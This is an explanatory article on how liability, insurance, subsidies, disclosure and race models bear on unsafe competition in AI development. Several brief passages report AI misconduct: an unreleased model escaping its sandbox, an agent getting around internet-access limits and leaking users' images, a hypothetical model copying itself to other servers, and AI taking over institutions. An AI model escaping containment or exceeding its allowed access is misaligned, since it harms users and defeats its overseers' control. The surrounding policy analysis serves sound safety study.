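# Market mechanisms for reducing unsafe competition in AI development, and their limits

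## Why an AI race rewards cutting corners on safety

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states hurry to build powerful AI systems before their rivals do, hoping for wealth or strategic advantage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, treats such competition as a risk in its own right, because developers in a hurry are more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, more precisely describes an unsafe race as one in which each team takes risks that society as a whole would call irresponsible. Teams may do this while knowing how hard such systems are to control, so a race can fit this description even if nobody in it is ignorant or malicious.

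Part of the problem is an externality, meaning a harm from a firm's activity that falls on people other than the firm and its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without the consent of the people shown. The developer saves money by spending less on safeguards, while the victims suffer the psychological and social harm. The report adds that firms have even less reason to spend on safety when harms are spread across many people, appear late or are hard to trace to a source.

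Economists, lawyers and policy researchers have proposed market mechanisms to change these incentives. A market mechanism changes what firms pay, earn or can trade, but lets them choose how to respond. The proposals include legal liability for harm, compulsory insurance, competing private inspectors, taxes and subsidies, tradable permits for computing power, pledges to share extreme profits, and changes in who owns the competing firms. Under a direct rule, by contrast, such as a ban or a licence, the government decides what a firm may do. In June 2026 the US government came close to this kind of control when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). A market mechanism might instead have made OpenAI pay for any damage the model caused and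 let the company choose the release date. Some policies combine the two. A law that requires developers to insure is a direct rule, but the premium they then pay works as a price.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model that later work on AI races often builds on. In this model, several developers compete to build the first transformative AI system. Each has a capability, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the developer with the highest score wins.

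Only the winner's precautions then matter. With probability *s*, the system works and the winner receives a payoff of 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone receives 0. If the system works, each loser receives 1 minus enmity, a number that measures how much developers mind a rival winning. Enmity is 0 if a developer does not mind who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as the disaster.

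Suppose now that every developer knows every other's capability. The leader has a capability of 0.5, its closest rival has 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader picks a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0, and the rival can beat that score with any safety level below 0.3. The rival has reason to do so, because a level just below 0.3 gives it almost a 30% chance of the prize, whereas losing gives it nothing. The leader foresees this and picks a lower level. It stops at 0.2, the size of its lead, because the rival could then overtake only with a safety level below zero, which is impossible.

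The same reasoning gives the general rule. A rival that overtakes must run with a safety level lower than the leader's by at least the size of the lead, and that level is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − enmity) × *s*. The two are equal when

*s* = lead / enmity,

and the winner chooses this level, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. A lead of 0.2 therefore supports a safety level of 0.2 when enmity is 1, and 0.4 when enmity is 0.5. The most capable developer wins in either case, exactly as it would have done if everyone had taken full precautions. The race changes only how dangerous the victory is.

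To get an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues let each developer's capability fall at random, with equal likelihood, anywhere between 0 and some maximum. With *n* developers, the average lead of the first over the second is the maximum divided by *n* + 1. As long as the maximum is smaller than enmity, the average disaster risk is

1 − maximum capability / (enmity × (*n* + 1)).

With enmity 1, a maximum of 0.6 and two developers, that is 1 − 0.6/3, or 80%. With five developers it is 90%. These numbers illustrate how the model works but can't be used as forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity or capability on such a scale.

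The maximum capability measures how much skill and resources count in the race compared with what a developer gains by skimping on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that when the maximum is high, firms give up only a small proportion of their score to reach a given level of safety. A low maximum makes the trade-off between safety and performance steep, so a developer that takes precautions loses most of its chance of winning. As the maximum approaches zero, the only stable outcome is that nobody takes any precautions.

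The developer in this model knows that it would lose its whole prize in a disaster. The 80% therefore comes from the contest alone, without counting harm to outsiders. A real race adds an externality, because a disaster would harm outsiders too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a newer model that divides the obstacle to slowing down into the contest, the externality from the shared hazard, and impatience. The distinction matters for policy because making a firm pay for outsiders' losses addresses the externality but can leave the incentive to race for the prize.

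### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three cases: no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own; each developer knows only its own; or each developer knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following average disaster risks when the maximum capability is 0.6.

| Enmity | Developers | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
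|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 5 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 73% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 76% | 83% | 80% |

In every row, risk is lowest when developers don't know where they stand. Such a developer can't tell whether a small cut in safety would put it in front. The cut helps only if a rival is barely ahead, and it adds danger whenever the developer would have won anyway. Once positions are public, a close follower can see how much safety it would have to give up to take the lead, and the leader has to respond. The difference in risk between ignorant and fully informed developers grows when capability matters more. With two developers, enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give a risk of zero for ignorant developers and about 42% for fully informed ones, because some races are still close and everyone can see that they are.

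At the lower level of enmity in the table, developers that know only their own capability are more dangerous than those that know everyone's, so full openness is not always the worst case. A developer that knows it is weak and cannot see its rivals' capability has reason to take risks.

The 2013 report described ignorance as close to the real situation, since people knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. Developers today can test one another's released models, which moves them toward the informed cases, although Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies also hold more capable systems internally. A more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises, complicates the 2013 result. In it, two firms choose how fast to advance under a common disaster hazard, and hidden capabilities make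 it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because developers in the 2013 model choose only once, while firms that move repeatedly can check whether the other is still holding back if they can see its capabilities.

### Where a mechanism can act

The most direct way to reduce the incentive to cut corners is to narrow the gap between winning and losing. This lowers enmity, which measures how much a developer loses when another wins. With two developers and a maximum capability of 0.6, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk under full information from 80% to 60%. Bova and colleagues extend the model to include a pledge to share the winner's profits, which works by lowering enmity.

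A mechanism can also reduce what developers give up for safety. Armstrong and colleagues were pessimistic about this because technology largely determines how much developers gain from a shortcut. Their best suggestion was to steer research toward approaches in which risk-taking brings little return. A subsidy might do more than they expected, but only to the extent that money can replace the time and computing power that precautions use. Those demands can be substantial. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

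The model has no separate penalty for causing harm, because a disaster leaves everyone with nothing, but one is easy to add. Suppose that in the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity 1, a developer that causes a disaster must also pay a bill as large as the prize. A follower that overtakes with a safety level below 0.5 now expects to lose money, so it will not go that low. The leader can then raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.7. This works only if the developer still exists after the disaster and can pay.

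Fewer developers usually means less risk. Going from five developers to two lowers the risk in every row of the table, so Armstrong and colleagues favoured encouraging groups to merge. They found one exception. When capability matters a great deal and each developer knows only its own, extra competitors make it less likely that the winner is a weak developer taking risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports a similar finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that a more fragmented industry shifts its resources toward speed.

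Finally, a mechanism can change what buyers and rivals observe. Information about capability can intensify the race, while information about safety can ease it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers who divide the market in proportion to their speed. Buyers may find out that a developer has ignored safety, in which case nobody adopts its product. Suppose a careless developer works one and a half times as fast as a careful rival. It takes 60% of the market, compared with 50% at equal speed. Ignoring the cost of precautions, a chance of exposure above one in six wipes out that gain.

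### Whether developers do trade safety for speed

Theory supports the claim that competition reduces safety work more strongly than evidence from practice does. Bengio and colleagues write that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may face a competitive disadvantage, and that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. But they also report that twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most such measures are voluntary, and there is little evidence yet on how well they hold up over time.

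*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a direct test in which 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices added to the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

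Neither of the study's two main preregistered predictions came true. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% behaved no more safely than players facing 60%, and a person's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The opponent's previous move did predict them, in an analysis planned only after these results were known. In the fullest version of that analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just made one. The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. Race position was statistically significant in one full version of the analysis but not in the other.

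If this pattern carried over to companies, it would be a problem for any mechanism that works only by raising a developer's own expected loss, since a rise from 60% to 90% had so little effect. That is far from certain, because the players were individuals in a short game, with no lawyers, insurers or shareholders, and their Unsafe choices put no bystanders in danger.

OpenAI supplied the most prominent counterexamples in 2026. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that a coming model might reach the company's threshold for critical cyberattack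 capability. In September OpenAI dropped the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing (Reuters, via CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures*, 2026).

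OpenAI also disclosed that in September it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on a TechCrunch story, adds that OpenAI's rival Anthropic delayed the main training run of a new frontier model by six weeks.

These decisions show that competition leaves some room for caution. They fit the model, which predicts partial safety, and more of it for a developer with a comfortable lead. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that made the consequences of carelessness visible, including one in which an agent got around limits on its internet access and caused a leak of users' images. Anthropic's delay is more interesting because, by the company's account, no accident prompted it.

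AI executives themselves describe the competitive pressure. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued for common safety standards partly so that more cautious companies would not fall behind, as 凤凰网 reports. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Altman had earlier discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, though agreement may be difficult. Companies may have other motives for wanting rules for their competitors. Nobody has measured how much more these firms would spend on safety if they had no rivals, so the size of the effect is unknown.

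### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither defected than if both did. If this description is right, a promise to slow down means little unless something changes the payoffs, because each side would break it even if certain that the other would keep it. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently, and that any arms-control agreement would therefore be extremely unstable.

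*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay that quotes him, disputes the description. In its model, each of two sides either builds superintelligent AI or pauses. If both pause, nothing changes, and each gets 0. Whoever builds first may lose control of the system, which is a catastrophe for both sides. Suppose each side values winning at 1, losing at −1 and the catastrophe at −9, and has an even chance of winning if both build.

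If the chance of losing control is 5%, a side whose rival has paused expects 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 from building and 0 from pausing. It therefore builds, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building while the rival pauses is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the side does better to pause as well. It would still build if it expected its rival to build, since building is then worth −1.8 and pausing −2.6. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides pause and one in which both build, and both sides prefer the first.

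The switch from one game to the other comes when the chance of losing control equals

value of winning / (value of winning + badness of catastrophe),

which here is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. How bad it would be to lose the race drops out of the formula altogether. The fear of a rival's victory, which carries so much of the popular argument, therefore cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

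Real decision-makers may not put the risk above this threshold. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the danger at 10% or more, and Altman has called it "not zero." With the payoffs above, the threshold is exactly 10%, and "not zero" could be well below it. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two payoffs. One reader objected that an executive who expects superintelligence to end ageing may value winning enormously, and if winning is as good as catastrophe is bad, the threshold rises to 50%. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a broadly similar result by a different method, with low risk sustaining perpetual racing and high risk ruling it out.

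The externality raises this threshold. A company that counts only a third of the harm, because the rest falls on other people, treats the catastrophe as −3, and its threshold rises from 10% to 25%. If the probability of catastrophe is between those figures, the company would keep building even if its rival paused, while a decision-maker who counted all the harm would stop. Market mechanisms can lower the threshold by making the prize smaller or making the company bear more of the harm, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

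Once that has happened, each side wants to pause if the other does, so further penalties matter less than assurance that the other has paused. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would make them look much closer to any fixed limit. Pachocki accepts that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories, and the figures that OpenAI published to support it come from internal code that outsiders cannot check.

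## How much safety customers pay for

Customers already pay for some safety. A company that buys a chatbot wants true answers, so a developer whose model makes fewer mistakes can charge more or win more business. How much safety customers will pay for depends on who gets hurt when the model fails. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that hurt a firm's customers from those that hurt outsiders, and small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, but the distinction comes from older economic research on product safety. The examples below follow Trout's.

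| | Hurts the customer | Hurts outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's faulty advice and suffers a minor loss | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Rare and very costly | A coding agent puts a bug into a customer's core system, which shuts down | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

### Why competition protects customers better than outsiders

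Suppose an AI model's errors cost a customer $10 a year and the developer could remove them for $6. The customer would pay up to $10 more a year for the better model, so the developer gains by fixing it, and a rival that doesn't fix its errors loses sales. In the simplest economic models, this incentive alone produces the right amount of care. Competition can also produce too much care, because firms selling close substitutes may keep adding safety features to take one another's customers.

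Now suppose the same errors cost strangers $10. The strangers aren't customers, so spending the $6 raises a developer's costs without making its product better for buyers, and a rival that doesn't spend it can charge less. Deliberate misuse can even give developers an incentive to make models less safe, because people who want help with an attack are also customers, and a model that refuses is worth less to them.

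Some safety work protects both customers and other people, since a model that follows instructions reliably is less likely to harm anyone. But even customers get weak protection against rare disasters. They notice false answers within days, but could use a model for years without learning that it might one day bring down their systems. Trout therefore expects developers to work hard on reducing false answers, which keep AI out of valuable uses such as core banking, and to neglect rare catastrophes. Competition can also reduce the return on safety research, because the research costs about the same however many customers a developer has, and rivals can often copy the results.

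Some evidence suggests that developers neglect these risks. Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) reports that OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time but gave it only 1% to 2%. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. But OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a developer will sometimes stop for risks that fall largely on outsiders. Research on pollution, which also harms outsiders, doesn't settle whether competition causes the neglect. Farber and Martin found in 1986 that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted them.

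### What a chain of profit-seeking firms supplies

Many people use AI through a company that has built a product on someone else's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models such a market, with one provider and several competing client firms. In its example, several travel agencies use the same model to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty.

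Every firm maximizes its own profit. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, such as on collecting training data that teaches the model not to give unqualified advice. It then bargains with each client separately over the access fee. Next, each client decides how much safety training to add for its own use. Finally, the clients compete for customers.

Each client aims for a target level of safety and supplies whatever part of it the provider has not. The target is

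(β × *b* × *A* / λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

where *b* measures how much accidents cost the client when safety training is lacking, *A* is how strongly its profit responds to its costs, λ is the price of a unit of safety data, and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. A client therefore spends more when accidents are expensive and less when data is.

The clients' combined profit would be higher if they all aimed lower. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking customers from the others. It counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry they are only a transfer. With *m* clients whose products have a similarity of γ, between 0 and 1, a client's *A* is larger than the industry's by a factor of

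(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ).

With five clients and a similarity of 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1, each client then aims for about 53% more safety than would maximize the industry's profit.

More competitors do not necessarily bring more safety. In the same example, going from two clients to five lowers each client's target by about 17%, because each one sells less and so gains less from lower costs. Competition leads clients to set targets above the level that would be best for them jointly, but that level falls as the number of clients grows.

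The provider has the opposite problem, because its safety work helps every client but it pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose it charges flat subscriptions and captures half the benefit, and its contribution grows with the square root of the data it collects. As long as the clients still do some safety work of their own, the provider then collects about a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's profit. The clients would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each bargains alone and has no reason to pay for the others' benefit.

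In that situation, the clients make up for the provider's low spending, so the products are no less safe, but money is wasted because each client repeats work that the provider could have done once. The products end up less safe only if the provider's best contribution would have exceeded the clients' own target.

The same reasoning shows what different policies would do:

- **Fines** for accidents raise *b*. With β at 1, doubling *b* raises the clients' target by about 41%.
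- **Subsidies** for the clients' safety data lower λ, and halving it has the same effect as doubling *b*. A subsidy to the provider raises final safety only once the clients have stopped adding their own.
- **Audits** that hold the provider to a minimum make the clients cut back by the same amount, until the provider's contribution passes their target. Only a stricter minimum than that makes the final product safer.
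- **Minimum standards for the finished product** change nothing below the clients' target and raise safety above it.

Fines and strict standards also reduce profits, so clients may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Subsidies avoid this, but the public pays for them. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement throughout. In Tsoy's analysis, shifting existing liability from clients to the provider would not affect safety, because the provider would recover the cost through higher fees.

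Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that more safety data can steadily reduce. The model also includes only the accident costs that a firm bears through lost reputation or penalties. If a failure hurts only strangers and nobody blames or fines the client, *b* is zero for that failure and the client doesn't want to buy any safety against it.

### When a weak safety rule backfires

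*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer that builds a system and a specialist that adapts it for one use, with the two sharing the revenue. In this model, a minimum safety standard that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe than having no standard.

In the main example, revenue equals the product's performance plus its safety, and each firm gets half. Adding safety costs a firm the square of the amount it adds. Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. The developer then earns 0.25 from safety and spends 0.0625 on it, which leaves 0.1875.

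Suppose the government now requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, which it already exceeds. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must now bring the product up to 0.4 alone. The developer is better off, earning half of 0.4, or 0.2, at no expense, but final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this way, and Laufer and colleagues still found cases of this when they let the two firms negotiate how to split the revenue.

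Stricter rules for both firms can help everyone. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25 from it after costs. Neither firm would go that far on its own, because it would pay the full cost of its extra work and receive half the revenue.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum below the clients' safety target does no damage. Clients already fill any gap up to their target, so the minimum doesn't force them to do anything new that the provider could exploit. In Laufer and colleagues' model, when no rule applies, the specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer has done. The developer knows that cutting safety will make the final product worse, which restrains it until a rule makes the specialist cover the difference.

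This stems from different assumptions about costs. In Tsoy's model, each unit of data costs the same and brings less benefit than the last, so a client stops when another unit isn't worth its cost. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each unit is equally valuable but costs more to add than the last, so the specialist's stopping point depends on its own effort rather than the total. The models also differ in when payment is set. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after its safety work, so a less safe model earns less, while Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue split before anyone invests.

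Neither paper tests which description fits real companies. A client that sets a fixed budget for safety testing would behave like the specialist, and one that tests until the product meets an internal standard would behave like a travel agency in Tsoy's model. In both papers' models, a minimum safety requirement that binds only the developer of the underlying AI model never lowers safety, so it is the more cautious choice when nobody knows how clients will respond.

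### A reputation that rivals share

Developers could still lose business after a disaster that hurts only outsiders, because the public may blame the whole industry. Trout compares this with nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators that had nothing to do with it faced a public and regulatory backlash, and the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima strengthened opposition to nuclear power even in other countries.

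A shared reputation gives each firm some reason to take care, but less than the industry as a whole has. Suppose five equal developers would together lose $100 billion of business after a major AI accident. A precaution that makes one developer's accident less likely by one percentage point saves the industry $1 billion on average. The developer itself saves only $200 million, so it will refuse the precaution if it costs more than that. It can also free-ride on its rivals' safety spending, which protects its reputation as well as theirs.

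The danger would remain even if every developer had good intentions. If each of five developers independently has a 5% chance of mistaking an unsafe system for a safe one, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

American nuclear operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police one another. It inspects plants and gives their owners report cards. Arbel cites it as evidence that a safety culture can develop before regulators demand one. Trout puts more weight on the government's backing, and describes how the institute leaked damaging information to the federal regulator to force out two executives at one plant owner. The operators also founded the institute only after a disaster had shown them what they stood to lose.

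Companies that share a reputation can protect it by hiding problems as well as by fixing them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

### Giving buyers more reason to choose safety

Several proposals aim to strengthen demand for safety without telling developers what to build. This is hard when the buyer would not bear the losses from a failure. Suppose a freight company is choosing between two AI systems, one costing $5 million a year and a safer one costing $6 million. Each year the cheaper system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure that would cost strangers $50 billion and the freight company nothing. The expected harm is $5 million a year, so the safer system is worth the extra $1 million to society, but the freight company has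 no financial reason to pay it.

**Standard disclosures** would require developers to publish comparable facts about their systems and risks. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* proposes starting with the reports that American companies already file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Such filings let auditors, banks and journalists check information that a company would otherwise keep private. This could help customers learn about a product's faults before being harmed by them.

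Rare failures are harder to disclose because the developer may not know how likely they are. *AI Regulation*, a law review essay, warns that disclosure rules may call for information that nobody can collect. Showing with 95% confidence that a yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 years of comparable use without a failure, by a standard rule in statistics. A thousand customers would need 30 years to accumulate that much use, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Even if the developer knew and published the figure, the freight company would still buy the cheaper system. Disclosure would matter here only if it let someone else act, such as a court or a lawmaker.

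**Safety ratings** condense the information and add prestige. Arbel suggests a public leaderboard and a presidential medal for safety research, as part of a programme of rewards called catalytic regulation. As a precedent, Arbel cites a US workplace safety scheme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, although safer firms may be more likely to join. Arbel also argues that companies can't easily fake the achievements behind a high ranking. But Arbel notes that scores on safety tests tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a leaderboard could reward the most capable model.

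Arbel's main historical example is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959 and let its competitors use. Volvo built a famous brand on safety, but Ford was less successful when it offered seat belts for $9 extra in 1956. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Even Volvo's success is weak evidence for the hard case, because a seat belt protects the people inside the car, while the freight company would be buying protection for everyone else on the road. A safety rating would change the company's choice only if its own customers or staff objected to the cheaper system. Likewise, the race model in which buyers abandon a developer exposed as careless works only if buyers care about that carelessness.

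**Investor due diligence**, the checks investors make before putting money into a company, could put pressure on developers to be safe when customers don't. Investors care about anything that might reduce the company's value, including a disaster that harms people who aren't its customers. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If the developer is worth $20 billion and the failure would destroy it, shareholders have reason to take into account only $20 billion of the $50 billion in harm. If nobody traces the failure to the developer, or nobody can make it pay, they have reason to take into account almost none.

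**Public purchasing** makes the government the customer, and a government has reason to care about harm to strangers because many of them are its citizens. Arbel proposes giving developers who lead on safety priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data. This would reward safety in a way that private customers would not, but only in the government's share of the market. A developer could still sell a carefully checked system to federal agencies and a cheaper one to the freight company, unless the government made its contracts depend on the safety of everything the developer sells.

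Arbel proposes a tax credit for private buyers who use certified AI systems, and separate tax credits for safety research. Certification would cover qualities that markets don't fully price, such as safeguards against misuse. Because the credit would go to the buyer, foreign developers would also have a reason to get their systems certified, just as American energy-efficiency incentives gave foreign makers of appliances and cars a reason to qualify.

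This is the only proposal here that changes the freight company's own calculation. Arbel's illustrative 10% credit would take $600,000 off the safer system, which would still cost $400,000 more than its rival. The credit would have to exceed about 17% to change the company's decision. It would also have to rest on a certificate backed by testing that can detect a 1 in 10,000 risk, so the measurement problem applies here too. Whether licensed private inspectors could do that testing is a separate question.

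Arbel cites a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a sign of how much federal contracts matter even to leading developers. The government's purchasing power makes AI safer only when the agency spending the money values safety above speed and price.

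## Making developers pay for the harm they cause

Legal liability would let the strangers harmed by the $50 billion loss claim compensation from the freight company's AI supplier, giving the supplier a financial reason to prevent it. If they can collect from the developer of the cheaper system, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of that loss costs the developer $5 million a year on average. The developer would have to charge about $10 million to cover the risk, so the safer system, at $6 million, would become the better buy. The developer of the riskier system could instead reduce the risk by testing for longer, restricting what the system does or delaying the release.

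Tort law, which decides when one party must compensate another for an injury, may suit AI better than a tax does. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that nobody can yet measure the danger of a given training run well enough to tax it, but investigators can often trace an accident to one AI system and its developer. With climate change, by contrast, governments can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide and tax it, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory.

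### Negligence and strict liability

According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

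The difference matters most when the whole industry neglects a precaution. Suppose no developer yet uses a new monitoring method that costs $20 million and would prevent $100 million in expected harm to outsiders. A victim suing for negligence would have to learn that the method exists, persuade a court that a reasonable developer would have used it, and show that it would have prevented the injury. Courts can find an entire industry careless. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though most tugs didn't carry them. But Weil expects negligence to require only well-established safety practices. That standard is weak in a race, because the usual practice gets worse if every developer cuts its testing to keep up with the others.

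Strict liability would make the monitoring method profitable immediately, since the developer would save $100 million by spending $20 million. It would also make the developer liable for harm that reasonable precautions don't prevent. If a careful release would earn $200 million and still cause $300 million in expected harm, a developer facing only negligence claims would go ahead, because it would owe nothing for harm it caused without fault. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $100 million, so it would wait until it could make the system safer. Negligence suits cannot easily produce that delay because, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's longer legal article, current law does not count refraining from building or deploying a system as a reasonable precaution.

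Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals, and Weil compares AI to these activities in Noema. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would extend strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models. In a leaflet supporting the bill, the institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms.

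Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose each answer about safe doses of a medicine brings society $100 of benefit on average, earns the developer $5 and causes $20 of harm through rare misuse. Society gains from the answer, but a strictly liable developer loses $15 on it and would train the model to refuse. Weil would correct this with subsidies for beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy leaves the $15 loss in place, so the developer would take the money and still train the model to refuse. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would help, and legislators are unlikely to write one for each of a general-purpose model's many uses.

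The model bill avoids much of this problem by covering only catastrophic harm, but legislators would still have to decide which harms and capabilities count. A model that can attack a power grid unaided seems abnormally dangerous, while one that finds flaws in computer code is harder to classify because defenders need that ability as much as attackers do. Without a new statute, courts would also have difficulty applying the rule to AI developers, since they generally exempt activities in common use and rarely apply it to companies that only sell dangerous things.

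Ramakrishnan proposes letting juries infer negligence from a clear malfunction alone, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide. This would ease the burden of proof without making developers pay for every harmful use of a correct answer. Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and concludes that the government must regulate developers directly as well. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability can hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth.

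### When the damages exceed what a developer can pay

A developer is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages it might owe, and this weakens liability. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $50 billion. But the developer can lose no more than the $500 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is 1% of that, or $5 billion. It would refuse to spend $20 billion on a precaution that eliminated the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $50 billion in expected harm.

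Any harm beyond the first $500 billion makes no difference to the developer's finances. Once a damages award has bankrupted the company, it has no further financial reason to limit the harm, a point Weil makes in Noema about an AI system that kills a million people. Trout notes that the prospect of a government bailout further weakens the incentive to limit harm. If the disaster would destroy the developer's business even without a lawsuit, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, damages add nothing to what the developer already stands to lose.

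The threat of damages cannot deter developers of any size from risking a disaster that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue and no court would be left to hear the case. Nor can it deter them from risking an outcome in which people survive but lose control of their institutions to an AI system.

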